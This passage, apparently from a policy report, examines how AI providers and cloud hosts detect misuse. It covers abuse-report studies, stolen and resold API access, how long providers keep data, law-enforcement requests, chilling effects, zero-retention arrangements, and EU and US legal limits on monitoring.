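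The reports have some value despite their low yield. GAO estimated that between 2015 and 2018, 72% of investigators at six federal agencies used reports filed under the same law. ABA Banking Journal reports that more than 87% of the investigations the IRS's criminal branch recommended for prosecution over two years had a related filing. But financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports and 20.5 million reports of large cash transactions in fiscal 2024. With so many on file, a suspect may well have one that didn't prompt the investigation.

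Better software can save staff some work. The research review *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) cites a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB that cut manual reviews by 51% but missed 20% of suspicious cases.

Alerts about money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen money) are useful far more often. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that 61% of these alerts were useful under one institution's old rules and 89% under a new system. One likely reason is that much of the money comes from scam victims, who complain to banks that know which account received it.

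### Which AI misuses resemble card fraud

Card fraud detection works as well as it does because cardholders can tell from their bank statements which payments they didn't make, and they get money back for reporting them. The closest equivalent for an AI provider is a stolen API key. The key's owner gets a bill for requests they never made, so they have a strong reason to complain and can say when the requests occurred. The provider can then label those exact requests as misuse.

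A real person shown in a sexual image also knows the truth about it, but she doesn't get a monthly list of the images strangers have made of her. If she does complain, the provider can use her complaint as a label only if it can trace the image to a conversation.

Scam scripts are more like authorised payments. The victim finds out late and tells the bank, so the payment gets labelled as fraud but the conversation that produced the script does not. Scam victims often know little about how the fraud was set up, and malware victims usually know even less. In 11% of British scam cases, accounting for 24% of the losses, the banks' records don't establish whether the scam began online, by phone or in some other way.

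Questions about weapons and plans for violence resemble money laundering in that they are unlikely to be reported, because the user is content with the answer and nobody else sees it. A reviewer can't settle a doubtful case by asking the user, the way a bank's investigator calls a cardholder, because someone planning an attack would lie. The provider therefore has to train its classifiers largely on its own reviewers' decisions and on invented examples. If the reviewers mistake toxicology students for poisoners, the classifiers will learn the same mistake, and their test scores will still be high because the tests treat the reviewers' decisions as correct.

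Uploads of known child abuse images also have no complainant, but the provider doesn't need one because a hash match identifies them. New images are more like the weapons questions, because there is no existing hash to match them against.

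## Cloud hosting: abuse desks and automatic detection

A hosting company rents computers to customers, who use them to run websites, mail servers and other software. Like an AI provider, it controls the machines, but it traditionally doesn't look at what customers put on them. It learns of most abuse from outsiders who write to its abuse desk, the team that handles complaints. Researchers have tested how well these complaints work, in some cases by leaving a random group of abusive websites unreported for comparison.

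### From complaint to suspension

Suppose a criminal breaks into a bakery's website and adds a page that imitates a bank's login screen. The bank finds the page and emails the host's abuse desk a link and a screenshot. An employee opens the link, looks up which customer uses that internet address, and forwards the report to the bakery with a deadline. If the bakery does nothing, the host can suspend the site.

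If the criminal had registered his own domain name, the bank would have written to the registrar that sold it to him, which could have switched it off without harming anyone innocent. But switching off the bakery's name would take its whole shop offline. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017), a survey of the research, mentions a 2014 takedown after which one company said 1.8 million of its customers were still offline. An AI provider has the same problem when misuse comes from a stolen API key or from one user of a business customer.

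People who report a page can see whether it disappears, but not what the host did with their report. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) traces reports inside one Dutch host, using records that investigators copied when they raided it in 2020. The host received 1.3 million abuse reports in nine years and passed 2.6% of them on to the customer concerned. It had a reputation for tolerating abuse, so the figures below show how an unwilling company treats reports, and a typical host probably does better.

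| Type of abuse | Priority in industry guidelines | Reports | Share passed on to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM and other harmful content | Critical | 9,247 | 45.6% |
| Control servers for infected computers; floods of traffic meant to knock a site offline | High | 9,480 | 11.1% |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | Medium | 146,572 | 8.6% |
| Spam | Low | 40,118 | 19.0% |
| Scanning for open connections; comment spam | Very low | 68,546 | 3.9% |
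| Copyright and trademarks | Varies by country | 1,000,730 | 0.4% |

The host gave spam more attention than its priority would suggest because of Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spammers' internet addresses that mail services use to reject email. When the host ignored its reports, Spamhaus listed larger and larger blocks of the host's addresses, eventually all of them. On Christmas Day 2011, the host told the customer responsible that "thousands of people can't email because of you". The host forwarded 60% of Spamhaus's spam reports.

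The host also responded to reports that were easy to act on. It forwarded 72% of phishing reports from Netcraft, a company that checks its reports thoroughly and includes detailed evidence. Fail2Ban, a program that can complain automatically after several failed logins, sent at least 57,562 reports. The host rarely forwarded them. One automated system sent the same complaint every 15 seconds.

The host eventually set up a website for CSAM removal requests, probably under government pressure, and passed on 94% of the reports it received there. But passing on a report does not remove the material, and the host never dropped a customer over CSAM, not even one whose forums drew 382 reports.

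No outsider has Spamhaus's kind of leverage over an AI provider. If a customer uses a model to write scam letters, nobody can block the provider's other customers until the provider acts. Pressure has to come from regulators, courts or publicity, as it did with Grok.

### What a host can notice without reading files

A customer who rents a whole server installs the software, holds the passwords and may encrypt the disk, so the host can't easily look inside. Many customers also keep medical records or trade secrets there and wouldn't accept a host that read them. Hosts have little legal reason to try, since the EU shields them from liability and, as Jhaveri and colleagues note, the United States and Canada have similar protections. The abuse also usually hurts someone other than the host. Azure's monitoring of its AI customers therefore departs from normal hosting practice.

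Even so, the host carries the traffic, supplies the computing power and sends the bill, and each of these can reveal abuse. The Dutch host's monitoring detected servers sending floods of traffic. In January 2012, staff slowed one customer's connection after an attack had lasted hours. The host terminated four customers over such floods, which harmed its own network, and none for any other kind of abuse.

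If a small shop's server suddenly runs at full power day and night, an intruder may be using it to mine cryptocurrency. A login from a new country, followed by an order for fifty of the most expensive machines, suggests a stolen password. Payment and sign-up details can reveal people who open accounts in bulk. At the AI video service where Okta counted more than 105,000 suspicious sign-up attempts, some of the email addresses came from disposable email services.

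All these signals depend on unusual amounts or patterns of use. The fake login page on the bakery's site may get a few hundred visits and use almost no computing power, so the host sees no sign of it until the bank reports it.

### Trials of reporting

The clearest experiment on whether reports work dates from autumn 2011. For *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) took two months of reports that volunteers had sent to the anti-malware group StopBadware about websites spreading malware, and randomly divided them into three groups. For the first group, they emailed a notice with evidence of how the site spread malware. For the second, they emailed a brief notice without the evidence, and for the third they sent nothing. The emails went to hosts and site owners, or to registrars if criminals had set up the site themselves.

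| | Cleaned within 1 day | Cleaned within 16 days |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed notice | 32% | 62% |
| No notice | 13% | 45% |

Brief notices worked about as well as sending nothing, and a second notice from another source didn't help either. Of every 100 sites that were sent a detailed notice, about 62 were clean after 16 days, which is about 17 more than would have been clean without it.

Jhaveri and colleagues describe a later trial in which notices came from a free webmail address, a university or an anti-malware charity. In the first round, 65% to 80% of the reported sites were clean within 16 days, compared with 35% of the unreported ones. In the second round, the figures were 44% to 49% for reported sites and 26% for unreported ones. The differences between senders were not statistically significant.

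This result may be consistent with the Dutch records, where the sender mattered a great deal, because the senders in the trial all supplied evidence and none could punish a host that ignored a report. Netcraft's reports may have done well because they included evidence, and Spamhaus's because it could blocklist hosts, rather than because recipients recognised the names.

*Remedying Web Hijacking* (2016) provides larger but weaker evidence, from 760,935 cases of hijacked websites that Google identified in 2014–15. Direct messages to site owners raised the chance of a clean-up by over 50% and shortened infections by at least 62%. But Google could message only owners who had signed up for its alerts, and they were probably more careful than other owners to begin with.

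In another experiment covered by the survey, researchers rented web space from 22 hosting companies, broke into their own sites and reported them. Half the companies never replied. The researchers also sent false reports, and three of the 22 companies suspended the account or warned its owner. The sample is too small to give a reliable error rate, but the experiment shows that one unsupported email can be enough to get a site suspended.

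In most of these cases, the notice went to a victim who wanted the site repaired. An AI provider can expect similar cooperation from the owner of a stolen key, and perhaps from a business with a misbehaving user, but not from a fraudster. The finding about evidence probably applies better to AI providers. The provider's reporting form could ask for the full text of a scam message, the time it arrived, and any account numbers or web addresses in it, because an investigator has nothing to search for if a report only says "Your AI is being used for scams."

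### How quickly phishing does its damage

A host that acts on every good report may still be too late. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured this with the help of a large financial company. Many phishing pages load the logo and other images directly from the website they imitate. The real company's server therefore gets a request each time someone opens the fake page, and the request often shows that page's address.

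Between October 2018 and September 2019, the average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it after nearly nine hours, when about 63% of the victims had already visited. Browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect. The study measured detection and warnings, not removal, so it doesn't show how much damage occurred before hosts took the pages down. Its method also misses phishing pages that use their own copies of the impersonated site's images.

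Late reports were still worth sending because the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, and one campaign ran for almost nine months.

Newer studies give different figures for how long phishing sites survive. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) studied 690,502 phishing domains from July 2021 to October 2024 and found that they stayed reachable for an average of 11.5 days after detection. In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars and measured an average survival time of 70 minutes. The 70-minute average leaves out every domain that was still up after a month. It also covers only domains that criminals had registered themselves, whereas about a third of those in the first study belonged to hacked websites.

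Domains that Nosyk and colleagues did not report lasted 61 minutes on average, compared with 70 minutes for those they did, so the reports made no visible difference. All the domains were already on public lists of phishing sites, and the researchers suggest that registrars were following those lists or hearing from other people. A report adds little when a site is already widely known. A report to an AI provider is more likely to be the only one, because no public list shows which accounts are used to write scam letters.

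### The 2024 rules for domain names

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, has made action on good reports a contractual duty. Since 5 April 2024, registrars and the registries that run endings such as .com have had to stop or disrupt phishing, malware and similar abuse when someone presents solid evidence of it. (The rules don't cover most country endings, such as .de.)

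In the first six months, ICANN opened 192 investigations into companies that might have broken the rules, which led to the suspension of more than 2,700 domains. By April 2026, the totals had reached nearly 530 investigations and more than 25,000 domains, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*. By comparison, a study cited by Nosyk and colleagues counted 725,000 blocklisted domains that criminals had registered in the year 2022–23. ICANN's investigations therefore directly reach only a small part of the problem, and the rules can make a large difference only if registrars change their practices without waiting for an investigation.

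There are signs that some companies are handling abuse reports better. The DNS Research Federation, which tracks phishing and malware domains, found that the share dealt with within 24 hours rose from 13% in September 2024 to 20% in early 2025. Both figures date from after the rules took effect, so they can't show how much the rules contributed. *ICANN's anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect*, from the Dutch registry SIDN, concluded after a year that companies were clearly handling reports better, but left open whether this had reduced abuse. If phishing attacks still last about 21 hours, a response that takes more than a day comes after most of them have ended.

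### Stolen and resold access to AI models

Cloud companies also sell access to AI models, which gives criminals something new to steal or resell. One reseller that Okta investigated, Poison Claude, bought Amazon cloud accounts that held the $100 credit for new customers. It sent each of its own customers' requests through one of these accounts and charged 5% to 15% of the official price for Claude. Okta found the service through an advertisement that anyone on the relevant forums could read. The service's website openly explained the scheme, and a configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users.

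A second reseller, Ecomagent, had a sample reply on its website that contained an identification code typical of Google's Vertex platform. This suggested that Ecomagent was using Google's credits for start-ups, although the replies Okta got in its own test did not contain the code.

Okta reported its findings to Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Cloudflare. Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for websites including Poison Claude's, put a phishing warning in front of the service's main site. By 16 July 2026, Cloudflare had declined to act on a second address the service used.

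Resale also undermines the account-level monitoring that AI providers rely on. A reseller sends requests from hundreds of unrelated customers through a changing pool of accounts, so one person's requests may be spread over twenty accounts, and each account's history mixes many people. If the provider bans an account, the reseller can move the customers to another. The reseller can see who sent which prompt but has no reason to tell the provider.

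Microsoft sued a group that sold stolen access to its Azure OpenAI service. The complaint, filed in Virginia and made public in January 2025, says that in July 2024 Microsoft noticed API keys for the service being used to make prohibited content, then discovered that the keys had been stolen from paying customers. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged members of the group, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. By this account, Microsoft found the theft by noticing the content, although the customers could in principle have noticed it on their bills.

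Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with short-lived access tokens, so that a stolen token soon becomes useless. Okta sells software that does this, but the reasoning is sound. However, a thief who can keep getting new tokens would still have access.

### Opening the logs only after a strong signal

In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest a compromise that would let a cloud company look for misuse of the AI models it serves without reading every customer's prompts. Software would monitor the traffic automatically, but would keep and inspect particular logs only after a signal that is rarely wrong, such as one indicating work on a pathogen. They think the method would be most promising if it combined several signals, such as a classifier's flag and a sudden rise in computing use.

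Like the second check on flagged accounts, requiring both signals would reduce false alarms but miss more misuse, since it would overlook anyone whose computing use stays normal. It would prevent few false alarms about security firms, because a firm that searches its clients' software for weaknesses both writes prompts about hacking and uses a lot of computing power.

Goemans and colleagues would therefore spare verified users whose activity fits their legitimate business. That requires the cloud company to know who its customers are, and they acknowledge the objection that identity checks conflict with privacy law. Nosyk and colleagues found that, other things being equal, domain registrars that verified a phone number or email address had 70% fewer malicious registrations. But they also cite earlier research suggesting that checks can move abuse elsewhere. Spammers switched to other domain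 endings after China's .cn registry tightened its requirements and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. Someone who steals a verified account can also use it under the owner's identity.

The proposal is less useful when a customer rents bare machines and runs a model on them. The cloud company then has no prompts to classify, unless advances in confidential computing allow it to check them without seeing them. Otherwise it can monitor only computing use, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse will stand out there. A long search for software flaws might stand out if few other customers used as much computing power, but a single question about nerve agents takes no more computing power than a harmless question.

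## Privacy costs and legal limits

Goemans and colleagues propose that a cloud company open its logs only after a strong signal of misuse, but the company still has to store them first. Storing, scanning and reading a conversation expose the customer to different risks. Thieves, courts or the police may obtain a stored conversation long after it took place. A scan may wrongly flag an honest customer as a fraudster. An employee who reads the conversation may learn private details, such as an illness or a divorce.

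### What providers keep, and for how long

Google keeps developers' Gemini API prompts and the replies for 55 days to look for misuse, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Many other services keep text for a shorter time, or only after software has flagged it. The table below draws on the companies' published terms, including Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. It leaves out features that store data at the customer's request, such as saved files.

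| Service | Ordinary text | Text that software flagged or a person reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period given |
| Gemini models on Google Cloud | Not logged for abuse monitoring | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
| OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock | Not kept for abuse detection | Up to 30 days |
| Azure OpenAI | Not stored for automated review | Stored for human review; no period given |
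| Claude API, most models | Up to 30 days, or not at all | Up to 2 years |
| Claude API, strongest models | 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Gemini app | 18 months unless the user changes it | Up to 3 years after human review |
| Claude app | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |

Anthropic has published two different accounts of how long it keeps data from most models on its API. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company will delete prompts and outputs within 30 days. The newer *API and data retention* says it doesn't keep conversations by default, except with its strongest models. Microsoft doesn't give a number of days for Azure. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Simon (2025) pointed out that the company used to state a period of 30 days and had removed the sentence.

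If Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as a violation, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. It could then still have a record that a customer was suspected of fraud, which nobody could check because the conversation had been deleted.

Providers store text from consumer apps longest, largely because users want to find old chats again. Users can shorten this period. For example, if a Gemini user turns off the setting that saves activity, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours, though its reviewers may still read them to protect Google, its users or the public.

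### Which employees can read it

Microsoft's rules for Azure reviewers, which require secured workstations and managers' approval, are fairly typical of services for businesses. Google lets only authorised employees read flagged text from the Gemini API. Anthropic's strictest published rules cover business customers that used to have zero data retention, under which a provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after the response. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) states that no employee can read these customers' conversations by default, but that a small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

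More people may read consumer chats. Google's reviewers for the Gemini app include contractors, who read some chats to improve the model's answers and catch abuse. Google disconnects the chats from users' accounts before contractors see them, but that offers little protection to someone who has pasted in a tenancy agreement with her name and address.

When a cloud company resells a model, its own employees or the developer's may review customer data. In June 2026, customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's Bedrock had to let Amazon share their data with Anthropic, which required human review, as AWS explained at the launch. Amazon has since stopped sharing the data and does the review itself. Its documentation is inconsistent about how much its staff may read. AWS's *Data retention* allows human review of any request to these models, but the company's abuse detection page mentions it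 only for flagged traffic.

None of these terms gives the number of conversations that employees read. That number depends heavily on how well software sorts the flags first. In the earlier example with 10 million accounts, the second automated check would keep employees from reading the conversations of about 98,000 innocent people.

### Who can obtain it later

American police need a subpoena, court order or equivalent to get a user's name, email address or payment details from OpenAI, and a warrant to get conversations. OpenAI (2026) also requires the request to identify the account unambiguously, so a request that gives only the text of a scam letter and asks who wrote it doesn't qualify. OpenAI notifies the user before handing anything over, unless the law forbids it or there is an exceptional reason not to, such as danger to someone.

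OpenAI has published how often it disclosed data in the second half of 2025. The last column shows the number of requests in the first half of 2026.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Conversations and files | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

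Requests for account details nearly tripled in half a year, and requests for conversations nearly doubled. OpenAI may have had more users, or more detectives may have realised that suspects use ChatGPT. OpenAI still gave police the conversations of fewer than one user in a million, since ChatGPT passed 120 million users in the EU alone in late 2025, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). The table leaves out American national security requests, which the law allows OpenAI to report only as a range, here 0 to 249.

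Anthropic received far fewer requests in the same six months. It supplied data for both of the requests it lists for conversations, which covered eight accounts, and for 7 of the 20 requests for account details. It also received seven requests to preserve the records of 29 accounts while the authorities sought a warrant or another order. Under American law, such a request can require a company to keep the data it has for 90 days, and the authorities can ask for another 90. The request doesn't recover data the company has already deleted.

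A civil lawsuit can affect many more people. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, as part of a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others. OpenAI normally erased deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, but it had to keep them until late September, including those of people who had nothing to do with the newspaper. The order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

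The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The lawyers couldn't tell from account data whose conversations they were, so this was less intrusive for each person than a police warrant. But the sample contained far more conversations than the police are likely to have obtained from 84 accounts. A provider's stated retention period is only its normal practice, and a court can extend it for all users at once.

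### What people stop asking

Monitoring may change what people ask even if they are never flagged. The best evidence of such chilling effects comes from June 2013, when the press began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about American mass surveillance. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Jonathon Penney compared views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the disclosures. Views fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison, and a rising trend turned into a falling one.

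In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the United States and 40 other countries. They had people rate search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the American government or embarrass them in front of friends. Searches for the riskier terms fell by a few percent, much less than the drop on Wikipedia, though the two studies covered different subjects and used different measures.

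Both studies compare periods before and after the news, so other events that affect interest in terrorism, such as attacks and wars, could have affected the results. Elizabeth Stoycheff avoided this problem in an experiment published in 2016. She reminded some of her 255 participants that the government might monitor what they did online, then showed them a Facebook post about air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to speak up if they thought most others disagreed with them.

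All three studies are about government surveillance. People may mind a company's safety checks less, or they may mind them more because they tell a chatbot things they wouldn't type into a search engine. Suppose a million people a month ask a model about dangerous drug doses, and 100 of them mean to harm someone. If knowing about the monitoring deters 5% of the rest from asking, about 50,000 people go without an answer that might have kept them safe. Even if the monitoring also deters all 100 who mean harm, it deters about 500 people with no harmful intent for each of them.

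A provider could measure whether awareness of monitoring changes what users ask about. Software would check all users' chats, but the provider would tell a random group about it more prominently. The provider could then compare the topics this group and other users ask about, using a tool like Clio so that nobody has to read the chats.

### Why a report needs a log too

A provider that relies on outside reports still has to store conversations, which reduces its users' privacy. When the bank reports the letter about a supplier's new account number, the provider can find the customer only if it still has the conversation. A provider that didn't scan or store conversations would protect privacy very well, but it couldn't investigate most complaints.

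The length of storage matters because victims can be slow to report misuse. Suppose half of all reports arrive within 30 days of the conversation, half of the rest in the next 30 days, and so on. A provider that keeps text for 30 days could trace at most 50% of the reports. Keeping it for 55 days would raise that limit to 72%, but the provider would hold 83% more text at any time. Keeping it for 18 months would allow the provider to trace nearly all the reports, but it would hold about 18 times as much text as with the 30-day limit. Each additional month of storage therefore makes fewer new reports traceable while exposing the same amount of additional text.

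A provider can store every conversation without reading it, or have software scan every conversation and store none. With storage alone, no customer comes under suspicion until someone complains, but a hacker could later steal any customer's conversations, or a court could order the provider to hand them over. A journalist protecting a source has more to fear from this approach. Scanning without storage leaves little to steal, but it briefly puts every customer under suspicion, and the people wrongly flagged are those who write about unusual things. A crime novelist may have more to fear from scanning, because it can get her account suspended.

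Providers could match outside reports to user accounts without keeping whole conversations. Software could compute a fingerprint of each bank account number, phone number and web address a user types, and store it with that user's account. When a bank reports a number, the provider would compute its fingerprint and look for a match. A plain fingerprint wouldn't hide much, since a British bank account number has only eight digits and a computer can quickly try all hundred million possibilities. The software would have to mix in a secret key, so that only someone with the key could test a guess. The method would still miss a fraudster who never typed the number into the chat.

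### Zero retention and its exceptions

Business customers can often avoid having their prompts and outputs stored, but the terms vary. OpenAI offers two arrangements, both subject to its approval. Under "modified abuse monitoring", OpenAI leaves prompts and outputs out of its monitoring logs, but the customer can still use features that store data. Under zero data retention, OpenAI also switches off storage in some of those features. Under both arrangements, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules. Google Cloud exempts customers it bills by invoice from storage and lets others apply for an exemption. Amazon Bedrock customers can forbid storage themselves, and Bedrock then blocks requests to any model that requires it.

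Private individuals can't choose zero data retention. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that it never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans, and Anthropic doesn't offer it on its consumer plans either.

Some detection continues under all these arrangements. Classifiers still score requests as they come in. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results to enforce its rules, and may keep the text of flagged sessions for up to two years even if the customer has zero retention. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that employees can review and report them. On Azure, software may still review prompts as they arrive, but Microsoft doesn't store them for review or have anyone read them. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate as a result. If the software finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may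 ask the customer to turn human review back on to avoid losing access.

Under zero retention, providers can't look back at earlier requests. A check on one request can't reveal that somebody has sent the same forbidden question in 300 slightly different wordings, hoping that one gets through. Anthropic gave this as one reason when it withdrew zero retention for its strongest models on 9 June 2026. Businesses that wanted to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let the company keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The rule also covers the versions released since, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, and it applies on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds too.

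Many regulated firms objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. Banks, law firms and hospitals have duties about who may hold their clients' information, and they need new contracts and notices for each additional company that holds it. OpenAI took advantage on 19 August by announcing that it expected to serve its most advanced models without retaining businesses' data. Axios contrasted the two companies' policies in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic then temporarily let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention and promised a replacement, which it described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. On Bedrock, the temporary arrangement ends on 31 December 2026.

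In both companies' new systems, the text can stay in storage that the customer controls while the provider's software searches it for patterns across many requests. The systems differ in who gets the results. Anthropic's flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the company's system, Private Safety Processing, in which the customer sees the full alert and OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to restrict the customer.

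Sending the flag to the customer works well if someone has stolen the customer's key, or if one employee of a large bank is misbehaving. It works badly if the customer is the one misusing the model, because the flag would alert them that they had been detected. Both companies presumably rely on approving these customers individually. Anthropic also keeps its real-time classifiers and its power to enforce the rules.

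OpenAI has the opposite difficulty. Suppose 30% of its alerts are correct, as in the earlier example with two checks. A reviewer would normally read the conversations to find out which alerts are correct. If OpenAI can see only "cyber, high severity", it has to restrict customers on weak evidence, do nothing, or ask the customer to share the text. An honest customer has good reason to share it unless a duty of confidentiality forbids it. However, OpenAI may declare a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, with written notice. If it suspects severe risks, it may also store the text its classifiers flag and have people read it.

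### Checking text without exposing it

Engineers have several other ways to lower the privacy cost, and each of them reveals something.

Hash matching reveals the least, because an innocent picture produces no match and nobody looks at it. But users have to trust whoever compiles the list of fingerprints, because they can't inspect it. If someone added the fingerprint of a banned political cartoon, the software would find the cartoon as readily as an abuse image. The fingerprints can also leak information about the pictures. In 2021, the programmer Anish Athalye trained a neural network to turn PhotoDNA fingerprints back into rough thumbnails of the original pictures.

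Grouping conversations by topic, as Clio does, hides individuals as long as analysts study only overall patterns of use. To ban the accounts behind a spam network, someone has to trace the grouped conversations back to individual accounts. That removes the privacy protection for everyone in the group, including any honest user whose requests looked similar.

Storing only flagged text greatly reduces the amount of data the provider keeps. In the example with 10 million accounts, the first check flags about 1% of them, so the provider stores nothing from the other 99%. However, more than 99% of the accounts whose text it stores are innocent, and their flagged conversations are likely to be the ones they would least like anyone to see. The method also makes outside reports less useful. The provider most needs complaints about the 100 guilty accounts that the software missed, but it would have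 no text from those accounts to search.

The most ambitious method is confidential computing, which runs the model on hardware that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's operators can't read it. When the machine starts, its processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one it trusts before sending a prompt that only that machine can decrypt. A classifier can run inside this protected environment and send out only an alert.

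The provider still learns who sent a request, when, and roughly how long it was. The signed fingerprint proves that the software hasn't changed, but it doesn't show the customer what the classifier looks for. The provider could publish the classifier, but attackers could then practise against it. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about such systems by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Somebody has to approve each new version of the classifier because it changes the fingerprint. A customer who appeals a flag may have to give up the secrecy that the hardware provided.

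### What EU law forbids governments to demand

Ansari notes that monitoring each query affects users' privacy much more directly than overseeing a model's training does, and that the law has fallen behind the technology. Little law covers this area, and most of the relevant rules date from before chatbots.

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act prohibits governments from imposing a general duty on intermediaries, such as hosts, to monitor what they transmit or store or to search for illegal activity. It doesn't stop companies from searching voluntarily. Under Article 7, a host that does so in good faith doesn't lose its protection from liability just because it searched.

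The EU's Court of Justice had already interpreted the same ban in an older law. In 2011 and 2012, it rejected demands by a Belgian music rights society that an internet provider and a social network filter all their users' traffic or files for copyrighted music. But in 2019 it allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove copies of an insult that a court had already found illegal, and posts with equivalent wording, as long as Facebook didn't have to judge each one itself. By the same reasoning, a court could probably order an AI provider to block requests that use a particular woman's photograph, but not to examine every chat for signs of fraud.

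This assumes that the provider counts as an intermediary, which is as uncertain here as it is for Article 16 notices. If it doesn't, Article 8 may not protect it from an order to monitor its chats.

ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine puts pressure on OpenAI to scan more, although the ban still applies. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess the risks of the service every year, and again before it launches features that could seriously affect them. Slaughter and May list the spread of illegal content, harm to users' physical and mental well-being, and harm to fundamental rights among those risks. OpenAI must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. The Commission can't order it to scan everything, but it can decide that the company's measures are too weak, and more scanning would be an obvious response. Because privacy is a fundamental right, OpenAI would also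 have to explain why the extra scanning was proportionate.

Under European data protection law, a company needs a legal ground for handling personal data even when it scans voluntarily. For the Gemini app, Google relies on its "legitimate interests" and those of its users and the public in preventing fraud and abuse. The company must weigh those interests against the user's. A provider that kept everything for 18 months just to detect abuse might struggle to justify that when a competitor manages with 30 days. Services that carry messages between people face stricter rules, which caused the lapse in permission to scan for CSAM.

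### American law: a duty to report but not to search

American providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to NCMEC. Under the same statute, they don't have to monitor their users or search for it, so a company that never scans breaks no law and will rarely have anything to report. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to the trafficking and online enticement of children, and providers must now preserve what they report for a year instead of 90 days. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report and $1 million for later ones.

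A law requiring every provider to scan private messages could make convictions harder to get, which gives Congress a constitutional reason not to pass one. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, which normally needs a warrant to search private messages. The amendment doesn't restrict private companies acting for their own reasons, but if the government compels a company to search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The defendant can then ask the judge to throw out the evidence because the search was done without a warrant.

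Government encouragement may be enough to turn a private search into a government search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to give workers some drug tests and left others optional. The court held that even the optional tests counted as government searches, because the government had removed every legal obstacle to them and made plain that it wanted the results. The same argument could apply to proposals such as the STOP CSAM Act, which senators reintroduced in 2025 and which would expose providers to more lawsuits from victims. A company that scans because it fears ruinous lawsuits may not be acting voluntarily.

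Even when the company's search was private, the police need a warrant to go further than the company did. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four pictures attached to an email. An NCMEC analyst then opened the email and all four pictures. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was part of the government or its agent, and that opening the email and the other three pictures was a new search.

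Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open the matched picture itself when only software has compared its fingerprint and no employee has looked at it. In 2018 and 2020, two appeals courts decided that they didn't, because the match already made the file's contents practically certain. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court decided that they did, because Google's staff had never viewed the files. A fourth court agreed with *Wilson* in 2024 but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

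Under these rulings, if an employee reads a flagged conversation and quotes it in a report, the police can read what the employee read without first asking a judge. If sealed hardware sends out only an alert, the police know almost nothing and have to persuade a judge that the alert is good evidence. That would be harder with a classifier's score than with a hash match, because scores are often wrong when misuse is rare. Requiring a judge's decision before any person reads the conversation protects the customer but delays the police.

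The legal status of a search also depends on who prompted it. A provider that searches its logs after a victim complains is acting privately, but if a detective asks it to search a suspect's account, that may count as a government search.

### Telling the police about planned violence

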